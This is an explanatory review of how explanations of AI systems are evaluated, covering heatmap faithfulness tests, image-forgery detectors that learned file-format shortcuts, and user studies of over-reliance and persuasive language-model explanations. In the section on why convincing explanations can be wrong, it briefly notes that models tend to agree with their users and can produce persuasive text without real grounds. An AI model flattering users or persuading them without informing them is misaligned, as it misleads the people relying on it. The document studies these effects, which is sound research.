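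The averages don't support every ranking, though. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are practically tied on VGG16-ND, and the order of the best two methods on NFNet-F0 is uncertain.

A random order is also an easy control to beat. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) added an edge filter as a second control and removed segments of each picture instead of squares. Every method beat the random control on every network tested, and all except LIME also beat the edge filter. So deletion metrics measure more than noise, at least on average.

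The objection about single pictures still holds, because an average score can help a marketplace choose a heatmap method but can't show that the heatmap of a particular mug is faithful. Beating random pixels doesn't establish that the metric is valid either, since a map can contain some information about the detector and still misrepresent most of what the detector does.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) extends this doubt to the random-weights test. Producing convincing maps from a randomised network doesn't prove that a heatmap method is insensitive to the weights in general, because the network's architecture may be enough to produce such maps for that particular task. The paper concludes that heatmaps cannot currently be given concrete guarantees. Researchers can still get useful evidence by running the tests on the detector and the kind of photograph they care about,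 as Tomsett and colleagues also recommended.

### The case against explaining after the fact

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by about fifty researchers, objects to developers offering end-users post-hoc explanations as grounds for trust. These explanations are produced by a separate method after training, and better metrics would not remove the objection. The paper accepts the same tools for debugging and does not object to models simple enough to understand directly.

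Part of the argument comes from Afroogh and colleagues, who conclude that an explanation of a complex model can't be both faithful and understandable. A deep explanation follows the network's actual computation and is too complicated for most users, while a superficial one is easy to understand because it leaves out or distorts that computation.

They also offer a more formal argument. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be the detector and *M*<sub>2</sub> a simpler model that explains it. If *M*<sub>2</sub> matches *M*<sub>1</sub> completely and faithfully, *M*<sub>1</sub> was understandable after all and *M*<sub>2</sub> is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, someone needs a third model, *M*<sub>3</sub>, to explain how the first two are related. The same question then arises for *M*<sub>3</sub>, which leads to an infinite regress.

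The weak step is the demand for a third model. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but a traveller can check it against the streets without a second map to explain it. Similarly, a researcher doesn't need a complete account of either model to measure how well *M*<sub>2</sub> predicts the detector's response when someone removes the crack. The dilemma also overlooks that a short explanation can be true of one decision while leaving out most of the network, as with "The score falls by 0.40 without this region", which is both understandable and testable.

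The paper's empirical evidence varies in strength. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help clinicians recognise the bias, but the biased advice could account for the whole drop, so the figure alone doesn't show that the explanations did harm. In other experiments they cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats trust as a sign of quality.

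Afroogh and colleagues also describe a language model that assigned brain scans to imaging protocols. Removing the words that its heatmaps ranked highest sharply reduced its performance, yet experts found that the heatmaps often missed the clinically decisive terms. Afroogh's team treats this as evidence that the maps misrepresented the model, but it could equally mean that the maps were right and the model relied on the wrong words. They are still right, more broadly, that when a heatmap looks odd, users often can't tell whether the model, the map or the test is at fault.

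Comparing several heatmap methods may not settle how good an explanation is. Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques*, found that methods agreed only marginally on which features were critical. Some disagreement is harmless, because one method may identify necessary evidence and another sufficient evidence. But a user who sees only one map cannot know that another method would have marked different features.

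Afroogh and colleagues propose having experts verify AI systems' outputs as an alternative to explaining how the systems produce them. They compare this with acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors prescribe based on clinical trials although nobody fully understands how it works. Experts would test a system under controlled conditions, certify its performance and keep auditing it. They reject the compromise of having experts check post-hoc explanations, because approving an unfaithful one would create "expert-endorsed misinformation".

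The marketplace would learn from certification how often the detector is wrong on photographs like the ones its customers send, which no heatmap can show. The moderator would still have the harder job of working out which flags are wrong, because even a detector certified as 95% accurate will sometimes flag an honest customer, and the certificate doesn't identify which one. She still needs something in the photograph to check, such as the missing shadow, and the marketplace can point it out without presenting it as the detector's reason.

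## Does a well-placed heatmap show what the detector used?

Suppose the customer's editing tool regenerated the whole photograph while painting the crack onto the mug and left a faint trace in every pixel. The detector returns 0.93 because of that trace. The edit covers a fifth of the photograph, so a heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly puts only 20% inside the edit. A concentrated heatmap puts 80% there. Any region score will rank the concentrated map far above the even one, although the even map describes what the detector used.

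This could cost an honest customer money. If she photographs a real crack and brightens the picture with the same tool, the detector will find the same trace. A concentrated map would highlight the real crack, and the moderator would take it for a forgery.

The two views agree whenever the detector relies on the edit, but a researcher can't assume that it does when she interprets a region score, because that is what she wants to find out. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary image classification. People can mark where a target is but not which evidence a network used, so the marked target is only a stand-in for that evidence.

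### Brain tumours and the tissue around them

Their own experiment contains a likely example. They trained a classifier to sort brain scans into healthy scans and three kinds of tumour, and it classified 97.9% of the test scans correctly. They explained its predictions with a new variant of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map, while the variant keeps the derivatives' dominant spatial pattern and combines a coarse layer of the network with a finer one.

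To compare tumours of different sizes, they divided relevance mass by the share of the image the tumour covers. This ratio, called lift, is 1 for a uniform map. The earlier heatmap of the mug, with 45% of its relevance in 20% of the picture, has a lift of 2.25.

| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's F1 score | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average share of the image | 3.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
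| Median lift | 1.73 | 4.20 | 1.70 |
| Pointing game | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

The classifier recognises gliomas and meningiomas equally well, and the tumours are similar in size, but the heatmaps locate meningiomas far more often. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for each. A meningioma has sharp margins, so most of what identifies it is inside the marked outline. A glioma grows into the surrounding tissue and causes swelling there, and the classifier may use those signs. If it does, a heatmap that accurately shows them would score lower because it highlights tissue outside the outline.

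The study did not alter the tissue around the gliomas to test whether the classifier used it. All eight established heatmap methods also had a lower lift on gliomas, so the new method is not the cause. But a blurred tumour margin could make any heatmap less precise, even if the classifier used only the tumour.

The score for pituitary tumours is low because the heatmap is too coarse. The network's deepest layer has a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell. The peak of a map from that layer will usually miss the tumour, whichever part of the image the classifier used. Adding the finer layer raised the pointing score for these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

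In the same study, LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing score of the established methods, at 30.7%. When the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's final stage with random numbers, LayerCAM's maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM's. Randomising deeper layers as well lowered LayerCAM's correlation to 0.55. Its well-placed maps therefore depend on features that the network has learned, but hardly on how the classifier turns those features into a diagnosis.

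### Evidence outside the edit

In image forensics, evidence often lies outside the marked region. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, report that one detector labelled 91% of real photographs fake after they had only passed through an image generator's encoder and decoder.

*Seeing the Edit* measured how much of the evidence lies inside the edit. The researchers took 630 photographs edited with Google's Nano Banana and made two hybrids of each. One was the original photograph with the edited patch pasted in. The other was the editor's output with the original pixels pasted back over the edit, so no edit remained. All versions went through the same resizing and compression. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling each version from the original photograph, where guessing scores 50. The researchers had trained both detectors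 further on edits from the same tool.

| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Complete edited picture | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Edited patch only | 71.9 | 92.1 |
| Everything except the edit | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| Unedited patch, resized and compressed like the edit | 49.0 | 50.7 |

Both detectors found the tool's output more easily with the edit undone than they found the edit alone. A heatmap that highlights the patch therefore shows some of the evidence but leaves out a larger part. That larger part is outside the patch, probably because the trace is everywhere and the patch covers less than half of the picture. The researchers could not establish whether the trace comes from the regeneration, from the invisible watermark that Google adds, or from both.

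### A near-perfect score from file formats

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of this problem, uses photographs like the moderator's. The researchers collected 169,751 photographs from product reviews on a marketplace and made 16,776 fakes with ten image generators. They put all pictures of each product in either the training data or the test data, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing products.

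The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. About 9% of the test pictures are fake, so guessing would score about 0.09. Their strongest detector scored 0.9999, which they took as a sign that something was wrong. The marketplace stored its photographs as WebP files, while the fakes were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the test fakes to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

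Conversion might have destroyed real evidence, so the team ran the same test on five public detectors. The detectors' scores changed by at most 0.07, and some rose. All five were poor at the task to begin with, with none scoring above 0.30, but the result makes it unlikely that conversion alone caused the collapse.

Researchers already knew about this kind of shortcut. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors trained on GenImage, a large public collection, learn from JPEG compression and image size. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested six detectors on two datasets and found that such processing still strongly affected several leading methods.

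In their first attempt to repair the detector, Kuturin and colleagues converted the training fakes to WebP and retrained it. It scored 0.9976 on converted test pictures, but on fakes in their original files, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. Their own software had converted every fake in the training data and none of the real photographs, so the detector had learned to recognise the software's output. In a small manual check, it labelled every file that had passed through that software as fake, including real photographs.

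The successful repair gave both classes the same final conversion. The team had changed the detector's input features at the same time, so they trained twelve more detectors to separate the effects of the two changes. The shared conversion raised the score on original files by 0.176 (standard error 0.009), while the change of features had no effect on average. Their final detector scored 0.892.

The final detector was still somewhat sensitive to how a picture had been saved. When the team saved 3,000 test pictures in eight different ways, the detector's verdict changed at least once for 33% of them. A marketplace that changes its compression settings could therefore change who gets a refund.

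Compression usually leaves a trace throughout the file, as an editor does. A faithful heatmap of the original detector would have shown compression, but an edit mask contains no information about compression, so no region score could have exposed the shortcut.

### Maps that must beat a blob

Kuturin and colleagues then asked which heatmaps could serve as evidence beside the verdict. They compared fifteen methods with three trivial control maps made without using the detector: random noise, a blob at the centre, and the picture's edges. In the deletion test, which blurs pixels, a map passes only if it lowers the detector's score more than the random map does and the 95% range for the difference lies above zero. For region scores, a map must beat the better of the blob and the edge map.

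The main test used 200 photographs with local edits and 60 fully generated pictures. The team had already run a similar test, using 100 edited photographs, on the detector from the failed repair. The counts of maps tested below include the blob and the edge map.

| Detector | Edits it recognised | Maps that beat random deletion: edits | Maps that beat random deletion: generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
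| From the failed repair | 4 of 100 | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Final | 75 of 200 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Two successes in 26 comparisons is about what chance would produce, so the weaker detector gave no usable ranking of methods. This doesn't show that its maps were empty, because when a detector confidently labels nearly every edited picture real, there is hardly any "fake" score to explain. For occlusion, the 95% range was ten times as wide on the weaker detector as on the final one, far more than the 40% or so that halving the number of pictures would add. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of heatmap methods is specific to the detector.

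On the final detector, twelve of the fifteen real methods passed on edited photographs. The three that failed were all related to Grad-CAM. The table shows some of the maps, with an asterisk where the 95% range for the difference from random deletion excludes zero.

| Map | Deletion, edits | Deletion, generated | Pixel average precision | Relevance mass | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
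| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155* | +0.059* | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Pooling decomposition | +0.045* | +0.052* | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.058* | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |

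Occlusion passed both deletion tests with a pixel average precision of only 0.256, while the centre blob failed both despite scoring 0.462. On generated pictures, blurring the centre lowered the detector's score significantly less than blurring random patches. The edge map had the highest score in the pointing game.

The pooling decomposition is an even clearer example. It estimates how much each patch contributes to the picture summary that the detector's final stage receives, and takes only 0.15 seconds per picture, compared with 45 seconds for occlusion. It beat random deletion on both kinds of picture, but its average precision was lower than that of random noise, so a researcher who chose maps by their overlap with the edit would have discarded it.

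The region ensemble, one of the team's own methods, had the highest average precision, but it beat the blob by only 0.004. The ensemble combines the effect of blurring each superpixel, a search for the smallest region that still changes the score, and a measure of how unusual each patch looks.

The ensemble also shows how little a region score can depend on the detector. The team ran one version of it on both detectors and scored the maps on all 368 edits in their collection. The final detector recognised 142 edits and the weaker one 19, but average precision was 0.486 with the final detector and 0.471 with the weaker one, a difference well within the margin of error. *Ablation Path Saliency* warns that a heatmap method can be only as good at the pointing game as its classifier. Yet the ensemble's overlap was almost as high with a classifier that missed 95% of the edits, probably because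 superpixels follow the outlines of objects and both detectors process pictures with the same pretrained network.

A moderator would never see most of those maps, since she has no reason to open a heatmap for a photograph that the detector accepts as real. Kuturin and colleagues therefore also calculated scores with every missed edit counted as zero. This lowers the ensemble's score on the 200 photographs from 0.466 to 0.200 and the blob's from 0.462 to 0.175.

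### Why the centre wins

Photographers tend to put interesting things in the middle of the picture. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) uses this habit to explain why simple models that favour the centre are good at finding the main object in a photograph. The main object is often what someone wants to edit, so a heatmap that highlights the middle has a good chance of covering the edit.

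The blob also scores better on large edits. A square edit that covers more than a quarter of a square picture always includes the centre, because its sides are more than half as long as the picture's. In Kuturin and colleagues' collection, the median edit covers 8.4% of the picture and the largest covers 71%. The blob's average precision is 0.310 on edits that cover between 1% and 5% of the picture, and 0.884 on those that cover more than 35%.

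With the weaker detector, the region ensemble beat the blob by 0.098 on the small edits (95% range 0.026 to 0.169) but lost to it by 0.160 on the largest, so an overall average depends on the mix of edit sizes. The final detector showed the same pattern, although the team gave no ranges for it and had only eight of the largest edits. The small edits matter more to the moderator, because she could easily miss a hairline crack near the rim but hardly needs a heatmap to notice an object that fills a third of the photograph.

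The edge map probably succeeds in the pointing game for a similar reason, since the strongest edge in a picture often belongs to its most noticeable object.

### How secure the deletion results are

In the main experiment, Kuturin and colleagues deleted parts of the image only by blurring them. This favours occlusion, which makes its map by blurring one patch at a time. When they repeated the test on the weaker detector with the average colour instead of blur, the region ensemble's result changed from 0.84 below random deletion to 1.80 above it. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, so the reversal shows how unstable results on that detector were and gives no reason to prefer average colour. They didn't repeat the check on the final detector, where it would have been more informative.

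Random noise is also an easy control to beat. On edited photographs, blurring the centre lowered the score by 0.037 more than blurring random patches did. That difference was not significant, but the pooling decomposition passed with a difference of only 0.045, and the study doesn't report a direct comparison between it and the centre blur. The random map is also more scattered than most heatmaps, a difference that affected the results in Song and colleagues' experiments.

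Another weakness of the region scores is that the masks mark the area someone asked the tool to change, which can differ from the area it actually changed. For pictures edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. The median was 1.1% for FLUX and 0.2% for Bria, another editing tool. In 37 of the 368 pictures, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. GPT Image 2 also made 78 of the 101 small edits, so the evidence that a real method beats the blob on small edits comes mostly from the tool with the least accurate masks.

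The study involved no moderators. Kuturin and colleagues think an explanation must beat a trivial control to be faithful, but that beating one isn't enough. They would still show users the region ensemble, but as "a localiser, not an explanation".

### What a region score can establish

A region score measures how well a heatmap directs someone to the edit. A map that does this well is useful to a moderator even if it doesn't show what the detector used. It still has to score higher than the centre blob and the edge map on the same pictures, because otherwise she could do as well by looking at the middle of the photograph. Small and large edits have to be scored separately in this comparison.

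A mask can't show whether the detector used the edit. A researcher can get some evidence about that without a heatmap by giving real and fake pictures the same final conversion and then restoring the original pixels under the crack. If the fake score stays at 0.93, the detector didn't need the crack, and a map that shows only the crack misrepresents the basis for the verdict.

If the score does fall, a deletion test can show whether the heatmap identifies the pixels responsible, as long as the result holds for more than one way of deleting them. A heatmap from a different photograph is a convenient control because it has a realistic shape and, like most heatmaps, tends to highlight the centre.

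A map can pass the deletion test and still have a low region score. If neither an inaccurate mask nor a coarse grid explains the low score, the highlighted pixels outside the mask are worth examining, because they may reveal a shortcut the detector uses. For example, if maps keep highlighting the blank tabletop in photographs of edited mugs, the developer could compare how the real and fake files were saved.

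## Do region scores and preferences predict better decisions?

A well-placed heatmap shows the moderator where the crack is, but she still has to decide whether it is real. A computer can score thousands of heatmaps against edit masks without human participants, while an experiment on over-reliance can need hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers would save much effort if high region scores or high ratings reliably predicted better decisions.

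### Heatmaps against nearest examples

In an early test of this, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to check the labels that ResNet-34, a convolutional network, gave to ordinary photographs. Half the participants worked on ImageNet, which is mostly everyday objects and animals, and the other half on 120 breeds of dog. Each person saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

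Most of them also saw an explanation, which was either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score), or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. Another group saw a trivial control, a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier.

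| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest examples did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the control map, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest examples than with the label and confidence alone.

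The network was wrong on two-thirds of these pictures, and half of the pictures had small alterations designed to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for unaltered photographs with the usual mix of easy and hard cases. A program that accepted every ImageNet label above a fixed confidence would have been right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and the best group with a map reached 88.8%. People with the control map also beat the program by about six points or more, which means that much of the benefit didn't depend on information about the network. On dog pictures, the program scored 81.1%, and every group with a map did worse.

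The nearest examples probably helped on ImageNet because people could compare them with the photograph. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", the examples showed real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. A heatmap, by contrast, often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. But comparing examples with the photograph only helps people who can see the difference. On adversarial pictures of dogs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

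### Region scores and correct answers

Nguyen and colleagues then correlated three region scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps with how accurately people judged each picture. The scores were the pointing game, IoU, and localisation success, which requires an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. The other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 means the region score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

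These figures probably understate the true relationship. With 161 people answering 30 questions each, spread over five conditions and 450 ImageNet pictures, each combination of picture and explanation received only about two answers. A picture's measured accuracy was therefore mostly 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a very rough estimate of how often people in general would get it right. Such noise shrinks a correlation:

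$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance}+\text{noise variance}}}$$

Suppose people would judge the average picture correctly 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between pictures. The true variance is then 0.04, and having only two answers per picture adds noise variance of 0.06, so a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.35 would account for only 12% of the variation, and the correlations near zero would stay near zero after correcting for this noise.

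A more serious limit is that the researchers used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly. On these, people were right whenever they accepted the label, so the correlations can show whether a well-placed map encourages people to accept good advice, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice. The study also covers only two heatmap methods, too few to find out whether the method with the higher average region score also leads to better decisions, which a marketplace choosing between methods would want to know.

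In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found a similarly weak relationship. They ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in all. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers withheld the class names so that people had to use the explanation. For Grad-CAM, people's confidence had a near-zero correlation with three region scores, including the pointing game and IoU.

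In the same task, the heatmaps revealed little about errors. On photographs of birds, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. This corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.15, where 0 would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. In another task, people saw four predictions for one photograph, each with its heatmap, and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the network's first choice was correct, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

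In a version of the study with everyday photographs, people did slightly worse when Kim and colleagues revealed the class names. The team suggests that the names may have led people to favour whichever heatmap best covered the named object. If so, the participants did worse because they were applying a region score themselves.

Some evidence supports region scores. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) introduces a correction that removes relevance for objects that aren't in the picture, such as a sheep in a photograph of a horse and a dog. The researchers first checked the correction against exact outlines of the objects, then showed 200 people heatmaps with and without it and asked which class the model was focusing on. People identified the class more accurately with the corrected maps, and were more confident and trusting. A method tested on outlines therefore also helped people read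 heatmaps. But they didn't have to decide whether the model was right, which is harder.

### Ratings and the ability to predict a model

Asking people to rate explanations takes little more effort than computing a region score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such ratings indicate that an explanation has helped someone understand a model. Thirty-two undergraduates predicted the outputs of classifiers for film reviews and for personal data such as education and occupation, before and after seeing explanations. Half the outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed by always giving the true answer. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did".

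The table shows the results for the personal data. Each gain is the change in the share of outputs predicted correctly, with its 95% range. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, the decision boundary method shows which changes would reverse it, and the prototype method points to a similar known case. The composite explanation combines all four methods.

| Explanation | Average rating | Gain in percentage points |
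|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Composite | 5.10 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |

People liked the composite explanation, but it hardly improved their predictions. When students predicted how an edited input would change the output, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that those who rated an explanation highly were more likely to be right. The chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points when the rating rose from 4 to 5 for personal data, and by between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews.

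Those ranges include relationships strong enough to be useful. If accuracy rose by 5 points for each extra rating point, explanations rated 6 would go with 15 points more accuracy than explanations rated 3. The best-rated method in the table is also the only one with a significant gain, and across the five methods the ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 for both kinds of data. With only five methods, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. Hase and Bansal acknowledged that they had not ruled out a relationship.

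Researchers still use prediction tests like these, and some now have a language model make the predictions instead of a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can predict without using the explanation, in which case its success is not evidence of the explanation's quality.

### People prefer one explanation and decide better with another

A moderator's job is to make decisions, not to predict a model's output, and people may use an explanation differently in the two tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients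 it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw both types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when deciding for themselves | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
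| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. When they made the decisions themselves, they also trusted the ingredient list more, but they caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors with it. The team repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

The preferred explanation could still produce more correct decisions overall if the AI is accurate enough. Taking the figures at face value, the ingredient list gains 3 points when the AI is right and loses 15 when it is wrong, so the AI would have to be right more than 83% of the time. The 3-point gain was not significant, so this is only a possibility. For a marketplace with an accurate detector, the explanation that moderators prefer might raise team accuracy while exposing honest customers to more mistakes.

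Kim and colleagues found that people generally preferred to have an explanation. They asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. Yet the same participants had struggled to use the explanations to recognise errors. Their rating of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned how well they had done.

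*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to give finely graded ratings of vague concepts, and for hiding similarity values that some of the tested models use in their decisions. These objections mainly concern models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and they affect the Grad-CAM results much less.

Users may also dislike an accurate explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that if a model has learned a shortcut and the heatmap correctly highlights it, users may call the heatmap bad because they expected to see something else. A moderator choosing between heatmaps could then reject the only one that shows the detector's fault.

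### Persuasive text from language models

Unlike heatmaps, explanations from language models can contain arguments. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could follow an argument but probably not verify it. High-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges were correct. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

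The reasoning trace in the table is the text DeepSeek R1 generated before its answer. Other language models wrote the summary and the arguments afterwards. The *d′* values, calculated from the acceptance rates, measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
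| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but the table only partly supports this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by 14. The trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. With about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones per group, each *d′* has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so even the largest gap in the column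 could be due to chance.

In the last column, people rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the fact. They rated the trace least helpful, although it is the only one of these texts that the answering model wrote while working towards its answer. When people called a trace helpful, they were right about the answer 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they called it unhelpful. They gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already spotted an error in it.

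*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied persuasiveness directly. Its 320 participants predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others read one that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

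The team had registered in advance that it expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neutral explanations did significantly increase how often people followed the AI, but extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Following the AI more may not have helped because people followed its wrong predictions more often as well as its right ones.

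A small change in accuracy would have been hard to detect. When 70% of the advice is right, people who follow both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often become only 2 points more accurate. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Marusich and colleagues generated the same explanations with newer models, compared the texts, and expect similar results from those models.

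### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

These results make sense if people who can't check a claim judge it by its form. This is usually reasonable. A mechanic who names the faulty part and describes the wear on it has usually looked at the car. But a language model can produce the same kind of detail without having found anything, so the detail isn't good evidence of an inspection.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such text is so convincing. Developers train models to write coherent, helpful answers, and the models tend to agree with their users. The paper adds that how convincing the text is depends on the reader, since technical terms may impress a layperson while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning behind them.

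Participants' comments show this habit. In a follow-up study by Buçinca and colleagues, one person trusted the ingredient list because "the AI knows more about steak fat than I do", although the AI had only recognised a steak. In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), some participants found documents more credible when they contained statistics, although nobody had told them where the documents came from.

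Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that people put effort into an explanation when the task forces them to, as predicting the AI's output does. When they only have to make a decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. In the follow-up study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them examine the explanations more closely.

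A short calculation shows what the moderator loses by judging form. Suppose 80% of the photographs that the detector flags really are edited, so the odds of an edit are 4 to 1. Anything she notices should change those odds according to how often it occurs in each case:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{edited})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{genuine})}$$

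If the language model writes an equally fluent paragraph about every flagged photograph, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. She may feel more certain after reading the paragraph, but she has no reason to be.

The sentence about the missing shadow is useful to her even when it is false, provided that she checks it. Suppose 60% of painted cracks cast no shadow, compared with 5% of real ones. If she finds no shadow, the odds that the crack is painted rise to 48 to 1, a probability of 98%. If she finds one, the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, and she might ask the customer for a second photograph.

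### Explanations that people can check

Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight factual claims each, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could check the verdict by opening the two documents the AI had based it on, and then either used the verdict or chose to do more research.

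| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's right or wrong verdicts. All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, with a *d′* of about 1. Some participants said the explanations had helped them notice when the AI misread a document.

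This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't show that the documents prevented over-reliance. Warren and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment that provides some of the missing evidence. People who asked a language model questions relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But they clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, so the mere presence of the sources may have made them more careful.

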